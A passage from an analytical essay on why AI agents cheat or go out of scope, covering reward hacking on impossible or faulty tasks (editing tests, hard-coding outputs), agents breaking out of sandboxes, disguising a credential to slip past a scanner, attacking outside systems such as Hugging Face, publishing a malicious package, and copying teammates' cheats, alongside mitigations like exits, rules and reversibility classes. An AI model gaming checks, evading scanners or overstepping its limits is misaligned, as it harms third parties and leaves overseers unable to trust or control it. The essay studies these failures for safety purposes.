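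The creators' estimate of the share of impossible targets, which METR cites, is higher, at roughly 30–40%. If that share applies to the tasks, about 270 to 360 of them are impossible, and models must have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that supposedly have no intended solution. The estimate may be too high, or agents may have got those flags by other methods and received full marks because the scorer checked only the flag.

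The 93% figure partly reflects which agents were still running. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, so it has less time to find a message board. Testing whether an impossible task changes what an agent does requires making tasks impossible on purpose.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming tasks from two existing benchmarks. It altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description of what the program should do. Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a wrong test, so any agent that passed had cheated.

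GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On shorter, self-contained problems with one changed result, it passed 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the expected output. Making the test files read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods, much as the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts.

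Models cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy than on impossible versions of harder ones, which complicates the usual explanation that hard tasks drive agents to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need more time to understand the code in a complex task. So difficulty might lead to cheating mainly when it prevents an agent from completing the task honestly but still leaves it able to cheat.

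Newer models do better on at least one measure. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven ImpossibleBench tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No agent edited the protected test in the 150 valid runs without a claim of authorisation, even when told that another agent had done so and gone unpunished. In another 52 runs, the agent received a forged message saying it had permission, and in 3 of them it edited the test. Two of those 3 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

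However, Zhang counted only edits to the test file, so he would have missed an agent that wrote a program to recognise the test. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used a broader measure and got a less reassuring result. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cheated in 23.6% of runs on problems with faulty checkers. That average overstates how common cheating is among current models, because Gomez had screened fourteen and dropped the six that cheated least.

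### Why developers want agents that keep trying

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. It also found that agents with more reasoning effort, meaning they could write more text while working on a problem, were more likely to join the message board. Some had limits far higher than any OpenAI offers its customers.

A rise like this can occur without any change in how an agent behaves, so it doesn't by itself show that long reasoning makes agents reckless. If agents have a constant 2% chance of finding the board in each hour they run, about 10% will have found it after 5 hours and about 64% after 50. But OpenAI reports that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, which fits the earlier point that each failed attempt uses up one of the familiar options. The rise probably reflects both longer running time and this change in behavior.

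Developers accept this because persistence makes agents useful for difficult work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which a model that gave up after its first failed idea would not have done.

Inside OpenAI, the same model often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped at those limits and returned to the user. In one test, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions said to post results publicly on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its work. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub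 post because they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox. This suggests that they had the same mistaken aim and that only their lack of persistence had kept them from publishing.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt, which contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these and later restored it with new safeguards.

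### Whether persistence can stay within limits

In principle, an agent can be persistent without crossing boundaries, because persistence is how long it keeps looking for a method, while a boundary limits which methods it will accept. A locksmith, for example, can work on a difficult lock all day without considering climbing in through a neighbour's window. The practical question is whether training can produce persistence without also producing boundary-crossing.

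ImpossibleBench gives some idea of how much extra attempts increase both success and cheating in ordinary conditions. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average pass rate on sound tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on a set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

Other evidence suggests that developers can improve on this. OpenAI noticed that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as a run went on. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, and this doesn't require an agent to give up sooner. But forgetting can't explain every case. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote during the attack that it was out of scope.

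After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often its models compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions from its products instead of the sparse ones it uses for research. This shows that the agents' methods could still change after training. Showing that the agents remained persistent would also require knowing whether they still solved as many tasks.

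### Cheating with the honest route open

AISI's incident is evidence that blocked routes are not the only reason agents go out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks do make models more likely to overstep, and its faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible in some runs. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended. The exercise was still hard, so an agent might have judged that deceiving a software maintainer was more likely to work.

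*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests the question more directly by giving agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they are free to ignore. Judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their assessments of the final submissions. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, on a task where the training and test data overlapped. It was lowest, at 16.3%, on a task whose data contained no real pattern to learn, so an honest agent could do no better than chance. This is nearly the opposite of what the impossible-task explanation predicts.

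The comparison isn't quite fair, because agents often looked at the test answers on that last task, and the judges counted this as hacking only if the submission used them. Some of the hacking on the other tasks may also have been carelessness, since an agent that trained on data too similar to the test set may not have noticed the similarity. A warning in the prompt to keep results valid reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, which one might expect if agents were failing to recognise the shortcuts.

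Gomez found the opposite pattern in programming, where cheating was close to zero on nine problems with sound checkers. The difference may depend on how much work a shortcut saves. An agent that can solve a problem properly in a few minutes gains little by cheating. Repairing broken tasks should remove one strong reason for agents to look for other methods, but it won't help where the intended method works and only takes longer than a shortcut.

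### A permitted way to stop

OpenAI names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the causes of the July incident. Agents in ExploitGym could either capture the flag or fail. An agent that correctly concluded that its assigned flaw was useless could not get credit for saying so.

OpenAI plans to train future models with scorers that reward them for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This reward is not enough by itself. If an agent cheats in one of eight attempts and reports the fault in another, and both attempts score 1, training strengthens both behaviors equally, so the scorer also has to stop rewarding the cheating. OpenAI says its new scorers will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

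Developers can also give agents a way to stop working on a faulty task without retraining the model. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in a task, they could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

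Gomez's study tested newer models more thoroughly. The eight models worked on nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. Others had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers, which means writing the expected output into the program instead of computing it. Each row below covers 360 runs.

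| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor the policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated. All the remaining cheating came from the two Gemini models, one of which, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% without them, so they were not using the tool as an excuse to give up. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault.

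Across all the study's conditions, a monitor reading the agents' reasoning and code comments found concerns about the test set-up in 44% of runs. Agents mentioned such concerns in their submissions in only 12% of runs, although they could always have done so. Gomez concludes that providing an exit isn't enough, and that developers have to design it so that agents will use it.

Zhang's results are consistent with this. Claude Fable 5.1 reported the contradiction to a human in all 13 of its basic runs when the instructions explicitly marked the tests as off limits, but in none of 7 runs when they used ImpossibleBench's wording, which tells the agent to stop if a test is flawed. The agent behaved acceptably in both cases, but stopping without reporting the fault leaves it in place for the next agent.

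There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of Gomez's effect. The prompt that introduced the reporting tool also told agents that using it "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the result reflects both the tool and the instruction to use it. Gomez also offered the tool only on faulty problems, so the study can't show how often agents would report a fault in a sound task that they found difficult. A company that rewards such reports in training would need to know this, because "this cannot be done" is also the easiest answer to a hard problem. Even OpenAI can't say with confidence which of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are impossible.

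It is also uncertain how well an exit would have worked in July. Gomez tested single agents on short problems, whereas the agents in OpenAI's test had budgets that could last for days and hundreds of other agents suggesting something else to try. Gomez notes that a tendency that training has strongly reinforced may be harder to redirect, and that agents working in groups could file false reports. Still, when PHASEONE10841 asked for help, it had already done most of the work that a good report requires, but it could find only other agents to read its request.

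## Whether the available tools or the agent's values decide the method

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been rewarded in training for going out of bounds, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. People who have studied the incidents disagree about whether a different model with the same tasks and tools would have done the same.

On one view, an agent's access decides its method, because any capable agent with a hard goal, a command line and a route to the internet will eventually find the same openings. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, comes close to this view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents, and she worries most about people giving capable agents the means to cause harm.

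The other view is that the agent's values decide the method. Agents with the same tools differ in which methods they will accept, so one with better values would have left Hugging Face alone. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, stresses in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He says developers still haven't managed to train this out, despite huge financial incentives to do so.

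Both camps can cite the fact that models from several companies have behaved this way. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders, and Scientific American reports that Meta has since disclosed a similar case, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. The tools may produce this behaviour in any capable model, or the companies may train their models in similar ways and instil the same bad disposition. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases where the tools stay the same and the model changes, or the reverse.

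### A simple model of the choice

An agent's tools fix which methods are possible. Its beliefs fix which of those it thinks of, how likely each one seems to work and whether each one seems permitted. Its values, meaning its stable dispositions about which methods are acceptable whatever the task, rank the methods that remain. One rough way to write this is to give each method $m$ a score of

$$p(m) - \lambda\,[1 - q(m)],$$

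where $p(m)$ is the chance of success as the agent sees it, $q(m)$ is the chance, again as the agent sees it, that the method is permitted, and $\lambda$ is how much chance of success the agent would give up to avoid a certain violation. The agent picks the method with the highest score. Language models don't calculate anything like this, but it shows how the parts combine.

Suppose an honest method has a 5% chance of working and a break-in has a 45% chance. An agent that is sure the break-in is forbidden uses the honest method if $\lambda$ is above 0.40. If it thinks there is an even chance that the target is part of the exercise, $\lambda$ must be above 0.80. If it is certain that the target is simulated, no value of $\lambda$ is high enough. A scrupulous agent can therefore break into a real target, as an unscrupulous one would, because it wrongly believes the target is simulated.

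The designers can also change the agent's situation instead of the agent. Even an agent with $\lambda = 0$ stays honest if they remove the tool that makes the break-in possible, or if they repair the task so that the honest method works 60% of the time. This is the best argument for concentrating on access, since correcting an agent's beliefs only helps if it has decent values, and improving its values only helps if its beliefs are roughly right. But the designers have to know which tool to remove. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and did not realise that they could reach it through the package store.

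### Why the blame may not divide into percentages

After an incident, it is tempting to ask how much of it was due to the tools and how much to the agent. There may be no answer. Suppose the chance that a run ends in an attack on an outside system is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Scrupulous agent | Unscrupulous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | 0% | 1% |
| Broad tools | 1% | 40% |

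The risk in the bottom right-hand corner is 40%. Narrow tools would have cut it to 1%, so an investigator could attribute 97.5% of it to the tools. A scrupulous agent would also have cut it to 1%, so a colleague could attribute 97.5% to the agent's values. Both calculations are correct, and the shares add up to 195%. If they start from the top left-hand corner instead, broad tools alone add one point and an unscrupulous agent alone adds one, so the shares add up to only 5%. The other 38 points appear only when broad tools and an unscrupulous agent are combined, and nothing in the table justifies assigning them to either.

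Averaging the two calculations gives the tools and the agent 50% each. This split is a convention for dividing blame, and it does not mean that narrower tools would halve the risk.

Dividing the blame by percentage makes sense when the effects add up. If the four figures were 0%, 10%, 30% and 40%, broad tools would add 30 points whichever agent used them, and one could fairly give them three-quarters of the blame. Whether this works for real models depends on whether the differences between them stay the same when their circumstances change.

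### The same tools with different models

The July exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an agent invented people on GitHub, is a rough natural experiment because seven models worked on the same two simulated networks with open internet access. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all by GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5. Only one of those runs was Sol's, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5's.

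| Model | Runs | Runs out of scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine-to-one split between Mythos 5 and Sol is weaker evidence that the model matters than it looks. If the two were equally prone to go out of scope and every run was independent, a split that uneven would come up only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A number of runs also had the faulty prompt that made the exercise look unsolvable, and AISI's summary doesn't give the number of those that were Mythos 5's.

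The other five models never went out of scope, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they differ from Mythos 5. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model with the same tendency as Mythos 5 would stay within scope for nine runs about one time in eight. A weaker model may also stay within scope only because it never gets far enough to use an outside target.

A larger comparison shows smaller differences. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to look for cheating in capture-the-flag tasks, where cheating meant going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. Every model tested attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance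 can move each figure by about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart.

The models tried to cheat at similar rates but used different methods. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models got around the restrictions of their sandboxes. If the access they were given decided how the models behaved, one would expect similar rates, but one would also expect all the models to use roughly the same methods.

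AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It infers that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large effect on cheating. This is plausible, though the lack of a clear trend among a handful of models is weak evidence for any particular cause.

Models differ far more in tests of ordinary work. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheated in the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%, and that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

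Every model faced the same scenarios, so access can't explain why the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The large spread within Google also suggests that a company's general approach to safety matters less than how it trained a particular model. AISI's narrower range may partly reflect which models it compared, since all four rates are for OpenAI and Anthropic models. The tasks also differ. An agent doing a capture-the-flag task already has instructions to break into something, so going out of scope may be a smaller step for it than for an agent doing office work.

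Gray Swan's results reflect more than an agent's values. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An agent could do this because it knew about the other team and didn't care, or because it never checked whether anyone was using the file.

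### The same tools with different tasks

Anyone who holds the access view also has to explain why most agents with access do nothing wrong. Anthropic found successful break-ins in only 6 of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's report on the attack, a commenter noted that all or nearly all of the agents involved had ExploitGym tasks and was surprised that no others had joined in. Many agents doing other work at OpenAI relied on the same kind of package store.

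The commenter's explanation is that ExploitGym told agents to hack, threatened to fail them for using the wrong method, and gave many of them targets that nobody could break into. All three would affect the agent's choice without changing its tools or values. Agents on other tasks may also never have come across the message board. Either way, supporters of the access view are right to include a hard goal in their claim, because access alone seldom leads to an attack.

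### When the target turned out to be real

The models' written reasoning in the Anthropic incidents shows their beliefs in more detail, including how they responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued despite these signs. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its targets were real but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped.

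In the simple model, Mythos 5 had a false belief about where it was, and a scrupulous agent with the same belief might have done the same. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse because in two of its four runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is a mistake about permission. Anthropic reports no such reasoning for the other two runs, although its later analysis explains all the continued attacks that way. Only the research model's values seem to have changed the outcome, and only after it had broken into the company's application.

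Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison, since each model had a different exercise. The research model found that its target was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, which is strong evidence that the target was outside it, while Mythos 5 had to judge from subtler signs such as the security certificates of the sites it visited. Mythos 5 and the research model also had only one run each.

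Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to a failure of its test set-up than a failure of alignment. It thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. This conclusion is convenient for the model's developer, but it has some support, because the prompt had told Claude that there was no internet access. Even so, Anthropic says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in order to publish its malicious package fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and it plans more training on this.

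Mythos 5's reasoning is also a problem for any account that treats beliefs and values as separate. The agent first reached the correct conclusion, which would have required it to give up its plan, and then found poor reasons for a false conclusion that let it continue. People often reason this way when they want something, and an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may do so too. If so, its values partly caused its false belief.

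One could test this by comparing how often the agent mistakes real targets for simulated ones with how often it makes the opposite mistake. An agent that is merely bad at recognising simulations should sometimes mistake a simulated target for a real one and stop unnecessarily, while an agent that favours convenient beliefs should make far more mistakes that let it continue. A review that looks only for break-ins can't make this comparison, because it misses the unnecessary stops.

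### The same model with different instructions

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on the effect of instructions in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models the same 23 capture-the-flag tasks and the same tools, including web search. Solutions to all the tasks were available online. In the first condition, the prompt didn't mention cheating. In the second, it included a short rule to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or the solution elsewhere. In the third, a longer rule listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent tried to cheat, for all 22 models and for five of them.

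| Model | No rule | Short rule | Long rule with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | no valid runs | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated more than any other model and nearly four times as often as Qwen3 Coder Next. With the long rule, Claude Opus 4.8 never tried to cheat, while Qwen3 Coder Next tried as often as before. It is impossible to say which of the two has better values without specifying the prompt. How much the prompt affects cheating also depends on the model, so it is meaningless to assign percentage shares of the cheating to the prompt and the model's values.

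Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can move a result by about four tasks out of 23, or 17 percentage points. Opus 4.8's fall from 15 tasks to none is much too large to be due to chance. Qwen3 Coder Next's result stayed at four tasks in each condition, but chance could have masked a real change.

The word "cheating" is also a little unfair in the first condition. That prompt did not forbid looking up a solution, and the agent had a search tool. Opus 4.8 may have assumed that searching was allowed and stopped when it learned otherwise. That would be a change of belief, and it would support Anthropic's claim that stating the scope clearly prevents a lot of trouble.

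Beliefs can't explain all of the cheating, because in seven cases under the long rule, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then cheated anyway. The long rule banned both searching for published solutions and trying to get the answer from the test machinery. Between the first condition and the last, searches fell from 161 tasks to 25, but attempts to use the test machinery rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that had never done this without a rule began to do it. The share of tasks the agents solved honestly rose from 26.1% to 34.4%, so forbidding cheating did not make them less effective.

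OpenAI found a larger effect, a possible hundredfold fall in attacks on outside systems, when it replaced its sparse research set-up with the harness and instructions from its products. The product instructions for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a similar, earlier finding by Zhong and colleagues that stricter instructions cut cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tests, from over 85% to as little as 1%.

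OpenAI's result is preliminary, and its description leaves out a lot. The report attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex in another. It doesn't give the actual rates, so a hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

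A hundredfold reduction might still not have prevented the July attack. About 700 agents took part, so it would have left about seven, and it took only one agent to find the stolen logins and post them for the rest. But fewer attackers would also have recruited fewer others, so the number might have fallen further.

### Values, obedience or understanding of scope

An agent might behave better under OpenAI's product instructions because they give it information about the task's scope that it lacked, or because they prompt it to apply values it already has. It might also simply do what its instructions emphasise, in which case different instructions could make it behave worse.

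Many of the agents in the July attack wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, so lack of information is a poor explanation for the attack. They knew the limit but gave it too little weight. A prompt that emphasises limits could lead agents to give them more weight without telling them anything new.

Values are harder to separate from obedience, because both predict good behaviour when the instructions are good. Their predictions differ when the instructions say nothing about limits. Values, as defined here, hold whatever the task, so an agent that stays in scope only when told to has not shown that it values staying in scope. The sparse research prompt came close to testing this, and the agents failed. They may well have a stable disposition to follow clear and prominent instructions, though the results for Qwen3 Coder Next and Grok 4.20 suggest that some models lack even that.

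If a company writes its own prompts, an obedient agent may serve it nearly as well as one with good values. Obedience helps less when the instructions come from another agent, a customer or a forged message, or when nobody has thought of the method the agent is about to use. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, presumably because nobody expected Claude to be able to reach anything real.

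An agent's behaviour can depend as much on what it sees other agents do as on its prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

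The models' values were the same throughout, so their beliefs must have changed. Agents may take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed. Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected, so permission can't be the whole explanation. A teammate's cheat also shows agents that a method exists and how to carry it out, and labelling it as rejected doesn't remove that information.

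The effect lasted when agents moved to a new problem with no record of anyone's work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The 32% figure is high partly because Vaid had told agents in some experiments that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which comes close to inviting them to cheat. The results still help explain the July attack. An agent that found the message board saw hundreds of others already breaking the rules, and tests of single agents would have given little warning of how it would respond.

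### Whether good values carry over to actions

Developers can rely on the values they train into a model only if those values affect what it does with tools as well as what it says. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested this with six leading models in six regulated fields. When given a harmful request, models often refused in the text but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt reinforced safety, and all six models did it.

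A chat answer, such as the one Thorstad got from GPT-4o, is therefore poor evidence of an agent's values. A refusal in words shows at most that the model recognises the kind of request people disapprove of. Rewording the system prompt also changed how safely the models used their tools, by 21 to 57 percentage points depending on the model, and a stable disposition shouldn't vary that much.

The same experiments included a system that checked the agents' tool calls as they ran. It reduced information leaks for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Software limits can therefore prevent harm without making the agent more careful, and the agent will still attempt forbidden calls if a limit fails.

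Training can do more than this in some cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. The training examples were quite different from the test, so the model had apparently learned something general. It also helped to train on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score there but did not improve its results in separate audits.

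A developer who trains a model on scenarios like those in a benchmark can get a low rate of cheating on that benchmark without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to make this harder, but developers can still write similar ones.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more cautious in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, since a method can generalize well in one study even if most attempts do not. His judgement still deserves some weight because he works at a company whose approach depends heavily on giving its models good character.

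An agent's values can also rule out one method but not another. The agent that helped break into Hugging Face vetoed a manipulative email while doing so. In the simple model, it had a high $\lambda$ for deceiving a person and a low one for using stolen credentials. Training may well have included many more examples of deception than of using stolen credentials. If so, a single number for how scrupulous an agent is leaves out most of what a designer needs to know.

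### Whether the failures are coherent at all

A rival account holds that many failures are neither a product of access nor a product of bad values, because the agent isn't consistently pursuing anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) builds on an idea that the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe in terms of a single goal. The paper divides a model's error into two parts:

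$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can come from bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, or from variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question ten times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its answer keeps changing, most of the error is variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error the error-incoherence, and compares failures where this share is high to industrial accidents. In one artificial setting, variance became the larger part of the error as the models got larger.

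One can apply this to going out of scope. Score a run 1 if the agent goes out of scope and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose it does so in a fraction $r$ of runs. Since the ideal score is 0, the bias is $r$ and the variance is $r(1-r)$. The total error is then

$$r^2 + r(1-r) = r,$$

and the incoherent share is $1 - r$. For Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, with $r = 0.21$, that share is 79%. For the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued every time, it is zero.

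On this measure, any rare behaviour counts as mostly incoherent, however deliberate each instance is, so the 79% does not prove that Mythos 5 was acting aimlessly. The agent that invented people on GitHub behaved differently from agents in other runs, but its behaviour within the run was quite coherent because it pursued the same aim throughout.

Some of the variation may also come from differences between the runs. If the agent went out of scope only when the prompt made the exercise look unsolvable, and always did so then, anyone who had the prompts could predict its behaviour completely, but pooling the runs would make it look random. Measuring the remaining randomness would require repeating runs with identical prompts and no traces from earlier agents.

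The account fits better where agents in the same position made opposite choices. During the July attack, one agent refused to take part while hundreds of others carried on. Nearly all the agents ran on the same research model, so a difference in trained values probably doesn't explain the refusal. But at the busiest point, over 90% of the agents on the message board were taking part. By the same arithmetic, incoherence made up less than a tenth of their error, and METR found that they mostly shared the aim of getting past the scorer. They were also influencing one another, so they may have agreed more than the same number of isolated agents would have.

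The distinction affects whether a designer can catch failures by running the agent twice and comparing the results. If an agent goes out of scope at random in 21% of runs, two independent runs will both do so only about 4% of the time, so comparing them will expose most failures. But if a broken task pushes every run the same way, the runs will agree and the comparison will miss the failure. Comparing runs also works only if their effects stay inside the sandbox until somebody has checked them, and the effects of Mythos 5's malicious package left the sandbox before that.

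## Actions that cannot be undone

Once an agent's actions have effects outside the sandbox, the important question is whether anyone can undo them. An action is irreversible if the people it affects can't undo its effects with an acceptable amount of money and effort. Applying this definition means asking who can restore what, how much money and effort that would take, and by when they could do it.

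Suppose an agent deletes a file that the company backs up every night. An administrator can restore last night's version in a few minutes, so the owner loses at most a day's work. But if the owner notices only after the company has overwritten the backup, the deletion cannot be undone.

The sender of an email can delete the stored copy, but nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read. A correction or apology may repair some of the harm.

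Nobody can make a published password secret again, but its owner can make it useless by changing it, which takes a minute. If an intruder uses the password before the change, the owner can't take back anything the intruder has copied.

Publishing a software package is the hardest of these actions to undo once strangers have installed it. PyPI removed the listing for Claude's malicious package, but 15 systems had already installed it. Each owner has to discover the problem and clean up their own machine. The publisher can't do this for them and may not know who they are.

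Deleting a file is the easiest of the four actions to reverse, even though it sounds the most drastic. An agent should therefore be more careful about sending and publishing than about commands containing the word "delete".

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take, so that software can decide before each call whether the agent needs approval.

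| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to a result the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
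| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person the agent acts for can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The backed-up file can meet all three conditions. The email fails the third, so it belongs in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. The published password and the installed package belong there too. A harmless note to a customer is therefore in the same class as a malicious package. Waghmare and Sufi accept this because they intend the classes to be used alongside a judgement of how serious the harm would be.

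Whether a command can be undone can depend on the setting. When Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box and closed the browser tab, reopening it restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers unless the page had saved it. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab can't tell whether a draft could be recovered.

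Other people's later work can also change whether an action can be undone. In eight tests on text files, the researchers restored a saved copy after somebody else had edited the file. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's edits every time. A more careful procedure merged the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file alone when they were on the same line. In Git, a system that programmers use to record changes to a project, if a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place. An undo command may be harder to reverse than the mistake it was meant to fix.

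The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the cases don't show how often undoing fails. The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi published draft classes for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, 75 of the final ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. The classes are more useful as questions to ask about a particular deployment than as permanent labels on tools.

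### When an agent should ask first

Suppose an action gains 10 if it is right, which has a 90% chance, and loses 200 if it is a mistake. Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11,$$

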